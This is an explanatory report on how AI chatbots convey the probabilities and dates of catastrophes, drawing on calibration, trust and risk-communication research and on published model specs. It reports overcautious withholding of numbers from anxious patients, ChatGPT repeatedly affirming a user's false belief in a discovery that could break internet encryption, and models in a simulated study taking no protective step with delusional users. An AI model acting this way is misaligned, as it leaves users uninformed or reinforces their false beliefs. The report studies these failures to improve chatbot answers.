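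### Withholding numbers

Chatbots can also err by withholding a number that would help. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker simulated patients who asked what words such as "rare" and "common" mean for a medical risk. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, and sent 800 questions to each of four models in March 2025. The table shows how often each model gave no number.

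| Model | All questions | Anxious wording | Severe condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 91.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 42.8% | 38.5% |

Anxious wording multiplied the odds of withholding a number by 4.63, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25. The odds are the chance of withholding a number divided by the chance of giving one. A model that withheld numbers from half of its calm users would withhold them from about 82% of anxious ones. Anxious users also got replies that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Vanderbilt Health, where two of the three researchers work, notes that patients prefer doctors to use numbers when describing risks.

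In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues instructed the models to state a single probability. The models did so, but their numbers were not always good. On average, they put "rare" at 4.2%, while the European Commission's guidance for drug labels reserves the word for side effects that affect at most 0.1% of people. In 33 of 40 combinations of model and word, the number changed significantly with the patient's tone or the severity of the condition, although the official definitions depend on neither. Instructing models to always give a number would therefore produce misleading figures in some cases where they now give none, unless they also looked up the published figure.

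Jackson and colleagues did not ask about catastrophes, and newer models have replaced all four that they tested. But people who ask when the world will end are often anxious, and they are asking about an extremely severe event. If the same tendency holds for newer models and for catastrophes, chatbots will be least likely to give these people the available probabilities. Chatbots should refuse to name the day of an earthquake, but they should still give the published chance of one over the next 30 years.

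### Words in place of numbers

Models often describe chances in words, such as "unlikely". To do this well, they also need words for how uncertain those chances are. Seismologists give a single figure, a little over 70%, for the chance of a damaging earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years. For the Nankai Trough, the Japanese committee gives two ranges that do not overlap. "Likely" might fit the first case, but in the second a model should also say clearly that the methods disagree.

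In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine models use words for likelihood and uncertainty. In one scenario, the model received 100 estimates of the chance of catastrophic floods in a region next year. It then chose one of seven words for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether a model uses stronger words for larger numbers, with a deduction for words it never uses. The researchers call this calibration, but the score doesn't measure whether events happen as often as the words suggest.

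GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most models used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. Giving the models a summary of the estimates did not help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

The low uncertainty scores partly reflect how Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty. They ranked the sets of estimates by the amount of imaginary data behind each, not by how widely the estimates were spread. With the same amount of data, estimates near 50% spread about twice as widely as estimates near 5%, so a model that judged uncertainty by spread lost points. When they ranked the sets by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 and three other models passed 0.40. Even the widest sets had a standard deviation of only about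 seven percentage points, which gave little reason to answer "completely uncertain". Still, 0.57 is far below 0.96, and a chatbot that uses "somewhat uncertain" for both the Bay Area and the Nankai Trough hides an important difference.

A model and its user may also attach different numbers to the same word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven probability expressions into percentages and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave them higher percentages. People's average figures for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. The gap seemed about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that difference is weak.

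If a model calls a disaster "unlikely" when its estimate is higher than the reader assumes, the reader will feel safer than the estimate justifies. Petridis and colleagues mostly tested how models read such words, but a model may use them differently when it writes. They therefore also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50.

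The direction of the mismatch also varies between studies. In Petridis and colleagues' study, models put "possible" at about 51%, while people put it at 37%. In Jackson and colleagues' medical questions, the older models put it at 30%, while people put it at 43%. Those models also gave "rare" and "uncommon" lower numbers than people did. A fixed correction, such as reading every "unlikely" as a few points higher, would therefore make some answers less accurate.

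Even a single model's hedges may mean different things on different subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models the same questions repeatedly and treated a claim as confident if the model's other answers did not contradict it. They then calculated the average confidence behind each hedge, such as "perhaps". For GPT-5, this average was off by 11 percentage points on new questions of the same type and by 26 points on questions of a different type. A user who has learned how much confidence a chatbot's "perhaps" indicates on trivia questions cannot assume that it indicates the same confidence on questions about a war.

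Agreement between repeated answers is also an unreliable sign of confidence when someone asks for a date. A model that defaults to 17 for any number from 1 to 30 will keep naming the 17th, and by this measure it will look almost certain.

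## How readers respond to dates, ranges and reassurance

Researchers have run many experiments on whether people understand and trust uncertain forecasts, including some forecasts from chatbots. They know less about fear, and most of the evidence on it comes from surveys, individual cases, and studies of health messages and weather warnings.

### Numbers and words

NATO's intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary in which "unlikely" means a chance of 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested whether readers interpret the words that way. They showed 1,202 people the NATO list, then an invented forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, that half would die. The forecast gave the chance in words, percentages or both, and each reader estimated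 the probability the analyst had in mind. The table covers readers who saw the full list with its percentages.

| Format | Estimates inside the intended range | Estimates of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 40% | 37% |
| Words and numbers | 69% | 9% |
| Numbers only | 69% | 6% |

Among people who saw only words, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, so the typical reader barely distinguished between them. The scenario may have exaggerated the problem, because the forecast concerned half of the civilians and some people may have repeated that figure. But words still did worse than numbers after Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50%. Even among people who saw numbers, almost a third gave an estimate outside the stated range.

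Adding words to the numbers did not help, and it can do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated a risk much more when they read "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone. But adding numbers to words usually helps. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reports that adding numbers to climate scientists' terms raised agreement with their official meanings from 28% to 54%.

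Words are least useful for small probabilities, and most answers about catastrophes in the near future involve small probabilities. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*, asked 49 surgeons which expressions they used for surgical risks. The surgeons listed 84, of which 56 came from only one surgeon each. Members of the public took the most popular expressions to mean higher risks than surgeons did. They also typically couldn't come up with enough different expressions to distinguish ten mostly low probabilities. Official scales conflict too. A 9% chance is "common" on the European scale for drug side effects and "very unlikely" on the scale that climate scientists use.

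Probability words can also influence readers in ways that numbers don't. Dhami and Mandel explain that "a small probability" draws attention to the event happening, while "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening, even when both describe the same chance. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people thought "possible" meant a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If this also holds for catastrophes, a chatbot that calls nuclear war "possible" will convey a higher probability than if it had used the same word for rain.

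### Ranges and trust

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. The experiments suggest that this depends on how they admit it.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 2,309 people in Britain figures for daily COVID-19 deaths in May 2020. Some saw a forecast that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week. Others saw the same forecast with a range of 371 to 1,081, or with a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. A separate group saw estimates for the previous week. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the numbers averaged 4.12 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with the vague sentence. The small rise with a range could be due to chance, but the fall with the vague sentence was too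 large for that. Neither addition affected trust in the people who produced the numbers.

In a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, Kerr and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in a current hospital statistic by 0.15 points, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.26. Both effects are small. They also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists generally.

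Readers can trust a range without taking in how wide it is. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people an unemployment figure with its original range, a range half as wide or a range twice as wide. The width did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to them. Readers may therefore find a forecast that an ocean current will collapse "between 2025 and 2095" about as uncertain as a forecast of "between 2045 and 2075", unless the answer explains what the width means.

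Lauren Howe and colleagues told 1,174 Americans that global warming would raise the sea by about four feet over the next century. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), adding that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But when people also read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways, that share was 4.9 points lower than among those who had read only "four feet". According to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account by one of the researchers, the range without the storm surge sentence also made people see the rising sea as a more serious problem.

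Many honest answers about catastrophes need a sentence like the one about storm surges. The dispute over the Atlantic currents, for example, is about whether the method can give a date at all. Readers might trust an answer more if it left out that dispute, but its range would then omit the largest source of doubt.

Ranges also make people more likely to follow advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 experiments with 17,615 people, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In most of the experiments, people predicted a result such as the total points in a football game, saw a statistical model's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit. Some saw only the model's best guess of 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. People followed the advice more often when it included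 a range in 11 of the 12 experiments, though the difference was not always statistically significant. One experiment used forecasts of COVID-19 deaths.

The quality of the advice did not change this effect. The ranges in these experiments came from real data, but a chatbot can invent a range, and the models in QuantSightBench gave ranges that were too narrow. An invented or overly narrow range may therefore persuade readers more than a single date would, while still giving them a false idea of the risk.

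People seem to dislike advisers who sound unsure of themselves more than they dislike uncertain forecasts. In 11 experiments with 4,806 people, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that people gave low ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not give lower ratings to advisers for using probabilities or ranges. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes, however, that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

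Readers disagree more than these averages show. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that between 25% and 49% of people took ranges for environmental health risks as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Readers may also fix on one end of a range. In older studies cited by *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization, and risk protection*, people considered the upper limit of a risk estimate the most reliable figure. In a range of dates, the alarming end is the earliest date. Those studies didn't test ranges of dates, but news headlines about the Atlantic currents emphasized 2025 over 2095.

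### Confident and hesitant chatbots

Chatbot users pay close attention to expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with particular phrases.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
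| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences mean little, but large ones are still informative. Two-thirds of people relied on "I would answer it's", even though the phrase expresses no particular confidence. A chatbot that names a day without claiming to be certain may therefore be almost as convincing as one that says it is certain.

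Hesitant wording from an AI system can help people avoid wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them could consult an AI system that was wrong half the time. People without the system got 74.2% of the questions right. Those with the system got 63.9% right when its answers contained no expressions of doubt, and 72.8% when some included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal wording, which attributed the doubt to the evidence, had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

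Users of the system that expressed doubt also intended to rely on it less, averaging 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.25 for the system that never expressed doubt. A company that judged the two versions by how much people liked using them would choose the one that led to more mistakes. Kim and colleagues caution that the system's expressions of doubt were poorly matched to its errors, so a better match might have helped users more.

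The largest of these experiments found smaller effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Answers marked as high-confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, against 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. Once people learned whether the answer was right, its correctness mattered far more than any label. Trust fell more, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence label, and the label's effect depended on whether the answer was right. Ulmer and colleagues report that in earlier research, speakers who sounded confident and turned out to be wrong lost more credibility than those who had hedged.

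The outcome of a catastrophe prediction can come too late to correct a user's belief in it. If a chatbot says that a war will start on Tuesday, the user finds out by Wednesday whether it was right, but a user who is told that civilization will end in 2047 may live with that date for two decades.

Eight people interviewed by Warren and colleagues disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. A "70%" beside a forecast of war could cause the same confusion unless the chatbot explains that the figure is the chance of war, not its confidence in its reply.

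A chatbot's manner can also affect people's judgment. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one, even though they could check the facts. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), sycophantic chats, in which the chatbot flatters the user or agrees with them, made people more confident in the answer they already leaned toward, while ordinary chats made them less confident. Neither experiment was about catastrophes, but people who ask for the date of a war often already suspect that it is close.

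Help from a chatbot can improve people's own forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One version of the assistant gave advice modeled on superforecasters, and another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than people who used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. One unusual question distorted these figures, and without it the gains were 41% for the superforecaster version and 29% for the overconfident one. The result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, whose system was wrong half the time, but it suggests that withholding every number, as many models do when a user sounds anxious, can leave people with a worse idea of what is likely to happen.

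### What named dates have done

None of these chatbot studies reports how anxious people felt after a chatbot gave them a date, gave them a range or declined to answer. In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty did not significantly affect mood, but their participants read about unemployment, tigers and past warming. Conclusions about frightened chatbot users are therefore inferences from other settings, including public reactions to prophecies.

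In 2021, a Japanese publisher reissued *The Future I Saw*, a comic book by Ryo Tatsuki. The 1999 cover mentioned a disaster in March 2011, the month of Japan's great earthquake and tsunami. The new edition added that the real disaster would come in July 2025. Rumors narrowed this to 5 July at 4:18 a.m., apparently because Tatsuki had recorded having a dream at that time on that day in 2021. The head of Japan's weather agency called the prediction a hoax.

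Some travelers still stayed away, especially from Hong Kong, where airlines cut flights to several Japanese cities. According to the Japan National Tourism Organization, arrivals from Hong Kong were about a third lower in June 2025 than a year earlier, and about 37% lower in July. Total arrivals in Japan rose in both months. The flight cuts and a swarm of earthquakes in southern Japan may account for part of the fall in Hong Kong arrivals, so these figures don't measure the prophecy's effect alone.

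The predicted disaster did not happen on 5 July. On 30 July, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula led Japan to issue tsunami warnings, and some people online said that the prophecy had come true. They had widened the prediction from a specific minute in Japan to a whole month anywhere in the Pacific. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more happen somewhere in the world about once a year, so any given month has roughly an 8% chance of one.

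The evidence is weaker for 23 September 2025, Joshua Mhlakela's earlier date for the rapture. Journalists reported that believers on TikTok said they had quit their jobs or given away possessions. Nobody counted how many people really did so, and some of the videos were jokes.

The American broadcaster Harold Camping predicted that the rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. *The Economics of Faith* (2016), by Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, describes an experiment run before that day, in which some of his followers chose between $5 immediately and a larger sum a few weeks later, after the predicted date. Nearly all of them took the $5, even when the later payment was hundreds of dollars. The result shows that belief in a date can lead people to make costly choices, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary reader would react to a date from a chatbot, because these people had joined a group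 built around the prophecy.

### Worry and repeated reassurance

Surveys show that worry about catastrophes is common. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. In an American Psychological Association poll in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 69% of American adults worried that the war would lead to nuclear war. In mid-2025, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In *The internet's latest obsession*, Walker (2026) links recent doomsday talk online to fears about war, AI and the economy.

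Surveys of this kind measure worry, not anxiety disorders, and cannot show what causes that worry. But they suggest that many people who ask a chatbot about the end of the world were worried before they asked.

Some readers will ask again and again. Psychologists have studied this pattern mainly in people who fear illness. Reassurance brings relief, so the person learns to deal with doubt by asking. No answer removes all doubt, so the fear returns, and the person asks again instead of learning to tolerate the doubt. In 1986, Salkovskis and Warwick described two patients with severe health anxiety whose fears eased after reassurance and then came back, though two cases cannot show how often this happens.

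Randomized trials also suggest that reassurance has limited effects, although they did not test repeated questions. Rolfe and Burton (2013) combined 14 trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to have a serious cause. Diagnostic tests did little or nothing to reduce the patients' anxiety or worry about illness, though tested patients later visited the doctor slightly less often.

If fears of catastrophe work in the same way, a chatbot could make the pattern worse, because it is available at any hour and will answer the same question repeatedly. A worried person who hears "2%" on Monday and "4%" on Tuesday may also think the danger has doubled, when the model has only worded its guess differently. The first honest answer is still useful because it gives the user new information, but a tenth answer on the same evening usually adds nothing.

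### Chatbots and apocalyptic delusions

In rarer cases, chatbots have strengthened a false belief about an impending disaster. In August 2025, the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he tried to warn government agencies. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it answered yes each time.

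For three weeks, Brooks's repeated questions got reassurance that a catastrophe was real. He finally described the discovery to Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero. This independent estimate helped him give up the belief.

Case reports cannot show how common such episodes are, or whether the people involved would have become delusional without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms or that they had beliefs about the apocalypse.

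In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user gradually became more delusional. Some of the scripts involved messianic beliefs. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help or took any other protective step. Because the users were simulated, the study shows how models respond but not how the conversations would affect people. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

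### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Saying too little about a danger can be as harmful as exaggerating it. By early 2009, months of small earthquakes had frightened people in L'Aquila, in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, was warning of a large earthquake. At the end of March, he reportedly expected one near Sulmona, about 50 km away, but it did not come. The authorities accused him of spreading alarm.

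On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met in L'Aquila with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency. In a television interview that day, De Bernardinis said the situation was favorable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed.

The claim about energy was wrong. Small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one, and they temporarily make one more likely. An international commission led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan reported in 2011 that a swarm of small earthquakes can multiply the chance of a large one many times, but the chance on any one day usually stays below 1%. An accurate answer would have been that the danger was higher than usual but still low, and that nobody could predict the day.

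A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outside after a strong tremor and spent the night in a car or a square. Relatives of some victims said the official reassurance had persuaded them to stay indoors after two tremors that night. They gave these accounts after the disaster, and nobody can know how many people would otherwise have gone out.

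In October 2012, a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that the men assessed the risk carelessly and gave false reassurance, but headlines around the world described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis' sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015.

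Sleeping elsewhere for a night is a small inconvenience for someone in an old stone house, so even a chance well below 1% could justify it, though it would not justify evacuating a whole city for weeks. The reassurance took that decision away from residents by implying there was nothing to decide. A chatbot can do the same when it tells a frightened person "you have nothing to worry about."

### Advice and false alarms

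Frightening messages persuade people more when they also say that people can protect themselves. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people in total, most of them from studies of health messages. Messages meant to frighten people changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.43 standard deviations if they also told people that they could protect themselves, and by 0.21 if they did not. The average person who got a message with this reassurance was more persuaded than about 67% of people who did not get a frightening message, compared with 58% for a message without it.

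Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which frightening messages backfired. A smaller analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) was less favorable. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it, and found that a greater threat changed behavior only when people felt able to act. Both analyses suggest that advice helps, but they measured persuasion, not distress, so they can't show whether it makes a frightened person feel better. Advice is also easier to give for an earthquake than for human extinction, which one person can do little to prevent.

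Repeated false alarms may teach people to ignore warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different records of tornado warnings. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect when they surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents said they would take shelter, and residents did not know how high that share was. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths but could not observe why people died, while Lim, Liu and Egnoto relied on what people said about their own behavior.

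About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. A chatbot that named a day would be wrong much more often, 98% of the time in the earlier example of a possible attack.

Including probabilities in warnings may make people more willing to follow them after false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. People followed the advice less when it had raised many false alarms. A slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference, but adding the probability of freezing led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. Participants saw the outcome every night and could learn how often frost followed a 30% forecast, but nobody gets that kind of practice with wars or great earthquakes.

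## What a model should say

Several AI companies publish rules for their models' behavior. The rules on honesty and uncertainty forbid invented dates and comforting falsehoods, but they don't specify when to give a probability, how to word it, or how much to tell someone who is frightened.

### What companies tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists predictions of the future among the sources of uncertainty. It ranks the answers a model can give from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

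This ranking is a reason not to name a day, even with a warning. In the earlier example of a 60% chance of an attack within 30 days, a chatbot that named a day would be wrong 49 times for every time it was right. Because a hedged wrong answer is worse than no answer, naming a day would make sense only if a right answer did more than 49 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. The ranking is less useful for deciding whether to give probabilities, because a single outcome can't show whether "60%" was right.

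OpenAI also told its models not to tell white lies, and gave the example of a user who has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive it. Saying that she surely will breaks the rule, because the model would be lying to reduce the user's anxiety. In the approved reply, the model acknowledges the user's fear, explains that it cannot predict what she will do, and offers advice on rebuilding trust. The same approach fits a frightened person who asks when the world will end, because they also want certainty about something nobody can know.

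The October 2025 rules also counted deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. By that standard, a chatbot that has the USGS earthquake estimate but replies only "nobody knows" comes close to lying by omission.

One piece of advice, however, was that models should describe their own uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" rather than percentages or confidence intervals, unless a user or developer explicitly asked for numbers.

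OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the 18 August version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is useful when someone asks about a prophecy. It also added a section on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits.

The 29 October version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that models should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI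 Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The main duties of honesty therefore still apply, but the advice against giving percentages may not. OpenAI adjusted some default behaviors in October and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The notes don't mention percentages, but the advice against them was largely about style, so it may have been retired too.

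Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also rules out white lies. Claude may choose what to emphasize and may put things kindly, but it should not mislead people or be deliberately vague. Mowshowitz sees a broad contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Both approaches lead to much the same answer about a catastrophe date, except that numbers fit Anthropic's calibration requirement better than "it might be" does.

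Other companies have published less that is relevant to dates. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app warn against factual errors that could endanger people, such as false alerts about natural disasters. xAI has published some of the standing instructions that Grok receives before a conversation, but these are closer to practical directions than principles. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, is mainly about keeping people in control of AI systems.

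Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) found compliance gaps of up to 20% when it tested 16 models from six developers. The rules can also lack guidance where it would help most, in difficult cases such as a frightened person demanding a date. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

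### Refusing, estimating, guessing and adapting

The simplest policy is to refuse to name a date. An invented date is almost always wrong, and people may act on it, as some travelers did when they canceled trips to Japan because of a disaster predicted for 5 July 2025. Developers can also test a flat rule more easily than good judgment. But the policy works only if the chatbot withholds nothing except the unsupported date, and refusals often leave out useful information too. The officials in L'Aquila could have refused to name a day and still told residents that the danger had risen. If the policy covered every date, it would also stop a chatbot from giving the date of an eclipse.

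Always giving a probability would help people decide whether to take precautions. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it pays for itself on average when the chance of the event is above *C*/*L*. For example, spending $200 to prevent $10,000 of damage is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 2%. Someone who hears only that the damage is "unlikely" can't tell whether the chance is above 2%.

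The main objection to requiring a number is that for some events nobody has a sound basis for one, so the model's answer will be unfounded. In the simulated cities described earlier, rare events had an average chance of 1.5%, but the models' average estimates ranged from 5% to 30%. People who relied on any of those estimates would have spent the $200 when it was not worth spending.

A chatbot could give its best guess at a date when the user asks for one, and clearly label it as such. Some people want a single date for good reasons, such as a planning exercise or a friendly bet, and know that it is a guess. Refusing them looks paternalistic, and one of OpenAI's five values is now to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves.

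Labels get lost, however, as the models' warnings did in the summary of Opper's poll about the Dajjal. Labelling a date only as a guess also leaves out what kind of guess it is. The best single date depends on which errors matter most, as the imaginary catastrophe showed. A useful label would define the date, for example as the year by which the chance of the catastrophe reaches 50%.

Finally, a chatbot could adapt the amount of detail to the user's state. A journalist may want every estimate and its source. Someone who cannot sleep may take in only two sentences, and a long list of risks may make the night worse. OpenAI's release notes for October 2025 describe a similar approach to users in distress, in which the model acknowledges their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

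This policy depends on the model's guess about a stranger's state of mind, and it can easily become a reason to hide things. The older models that Jackson and colleagues tested withheld numbers most often from anxious patients. OpenAI warns, in a passage of the revised Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what that person "really" wants.

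Many chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations, which makes the problem harder. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's models should not use what they know about a user merely because it is available, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have gotten a better answer without personalization. A chatbot that remembers a user panicking in March about a war should therefore still give that user the full estimate in June.

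These policies mostly stop conflicting if each applies only to the part of the answer it suits. A chatbot can refuse to name an unsupported day and still give a probability wherever a sound one exists. It can offer a single year if the same sentence explains what the year means. For a frightened user, it can change the length, order and tone of an answer, but not the facts. A calm person and an anxious person who ask the same question should come away with the same estimate.

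There is still disagreement about whether a model should offer its own estimate when no published one exists. Forecasting systems do well enough on some near-term events to make such estimates useful, but ordinary models have done little better than a coin flip when they had no market price to consult. A cautious rule would be for the model to give its own estimate only when the user asks, as a rough range labeled as its own.

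### Percentages or words

Two good arguments support OpenAI's 2025 advice against percentages. People rarely talk in percentages, so a chatbot that attaches one to every claim is tiring to read. A figure such as 37% also suggests that somebody calculated it, when the model may only have produced a plausible number. The numbers that models gave for the same medical term even changed with the patient's tone.

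But readers interpret words for probability very differently, as the experiments with NATO's vocabulary showed, and words work worst for the small chances that matter most in answers about catastrophes. Under the same section of the 2025 Spec, models were also meant to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes were high, and "it might happen" is very vague.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing published estimates with a model's own uncertainty. A chatbot that reports the USGS's 74% chance of a damaging earthquake is passing on a published result, which nothing in the 2025 advice forbids. OpenAI even included a sample answer that searches the web for the population of Paraguay and gives a figure of 6,972,807, with its source and date. The answer calls this figure approximate but doesn't round it. A model should likewise give published probabilities with their source and date,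 but with fewer digits.

The case against percentages is much stronger when the model has made up the number. Rounding solves part of the problem. If the true chance is 74.1%, saying "about three in four" adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. If the model says "likely" and the reader takes that to mean 60%, the bottom of NATO's official range, the reader's figure adds 0.02, about 245 times as much. For small chances, "about one in 1,000" is short, natural and still a number. But rounding doesn't help when the model has no basis for an estimate, and the model should then explain why it has no number.

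A model should avoid stating its confidence in its reply as a percentage, since readers could mistake the figure for the chance of the event.

A user who asks for the exact day of a catastrophe is asking for something more precise than a percentage. A rounded probability is closer to that request than "perhaps", so giving one arguably respects even the 2025 default.

### How to build an answer

The following steps put the useful part of the answer first and keep it short.

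1. Identify what the person is asking about. The event may be one that astronomers can calculate, a prophecy, an unfolding crisis, a hazard with a known rate or something without precedent. If the wording is ambiguous, it is usually better to state an assumption than to ask a question. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks about colleges in Rochester. The model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that it can do the same for another Rochester. With "the big one", it can assume an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more and mention that larger ones are less likely.

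2. Tell the person whether anyone can know the exact date. "Nobody can know" is right for an earthquake. For a possible military strike, a few officials may know, so the accurate reply is that no public information reveals the date.

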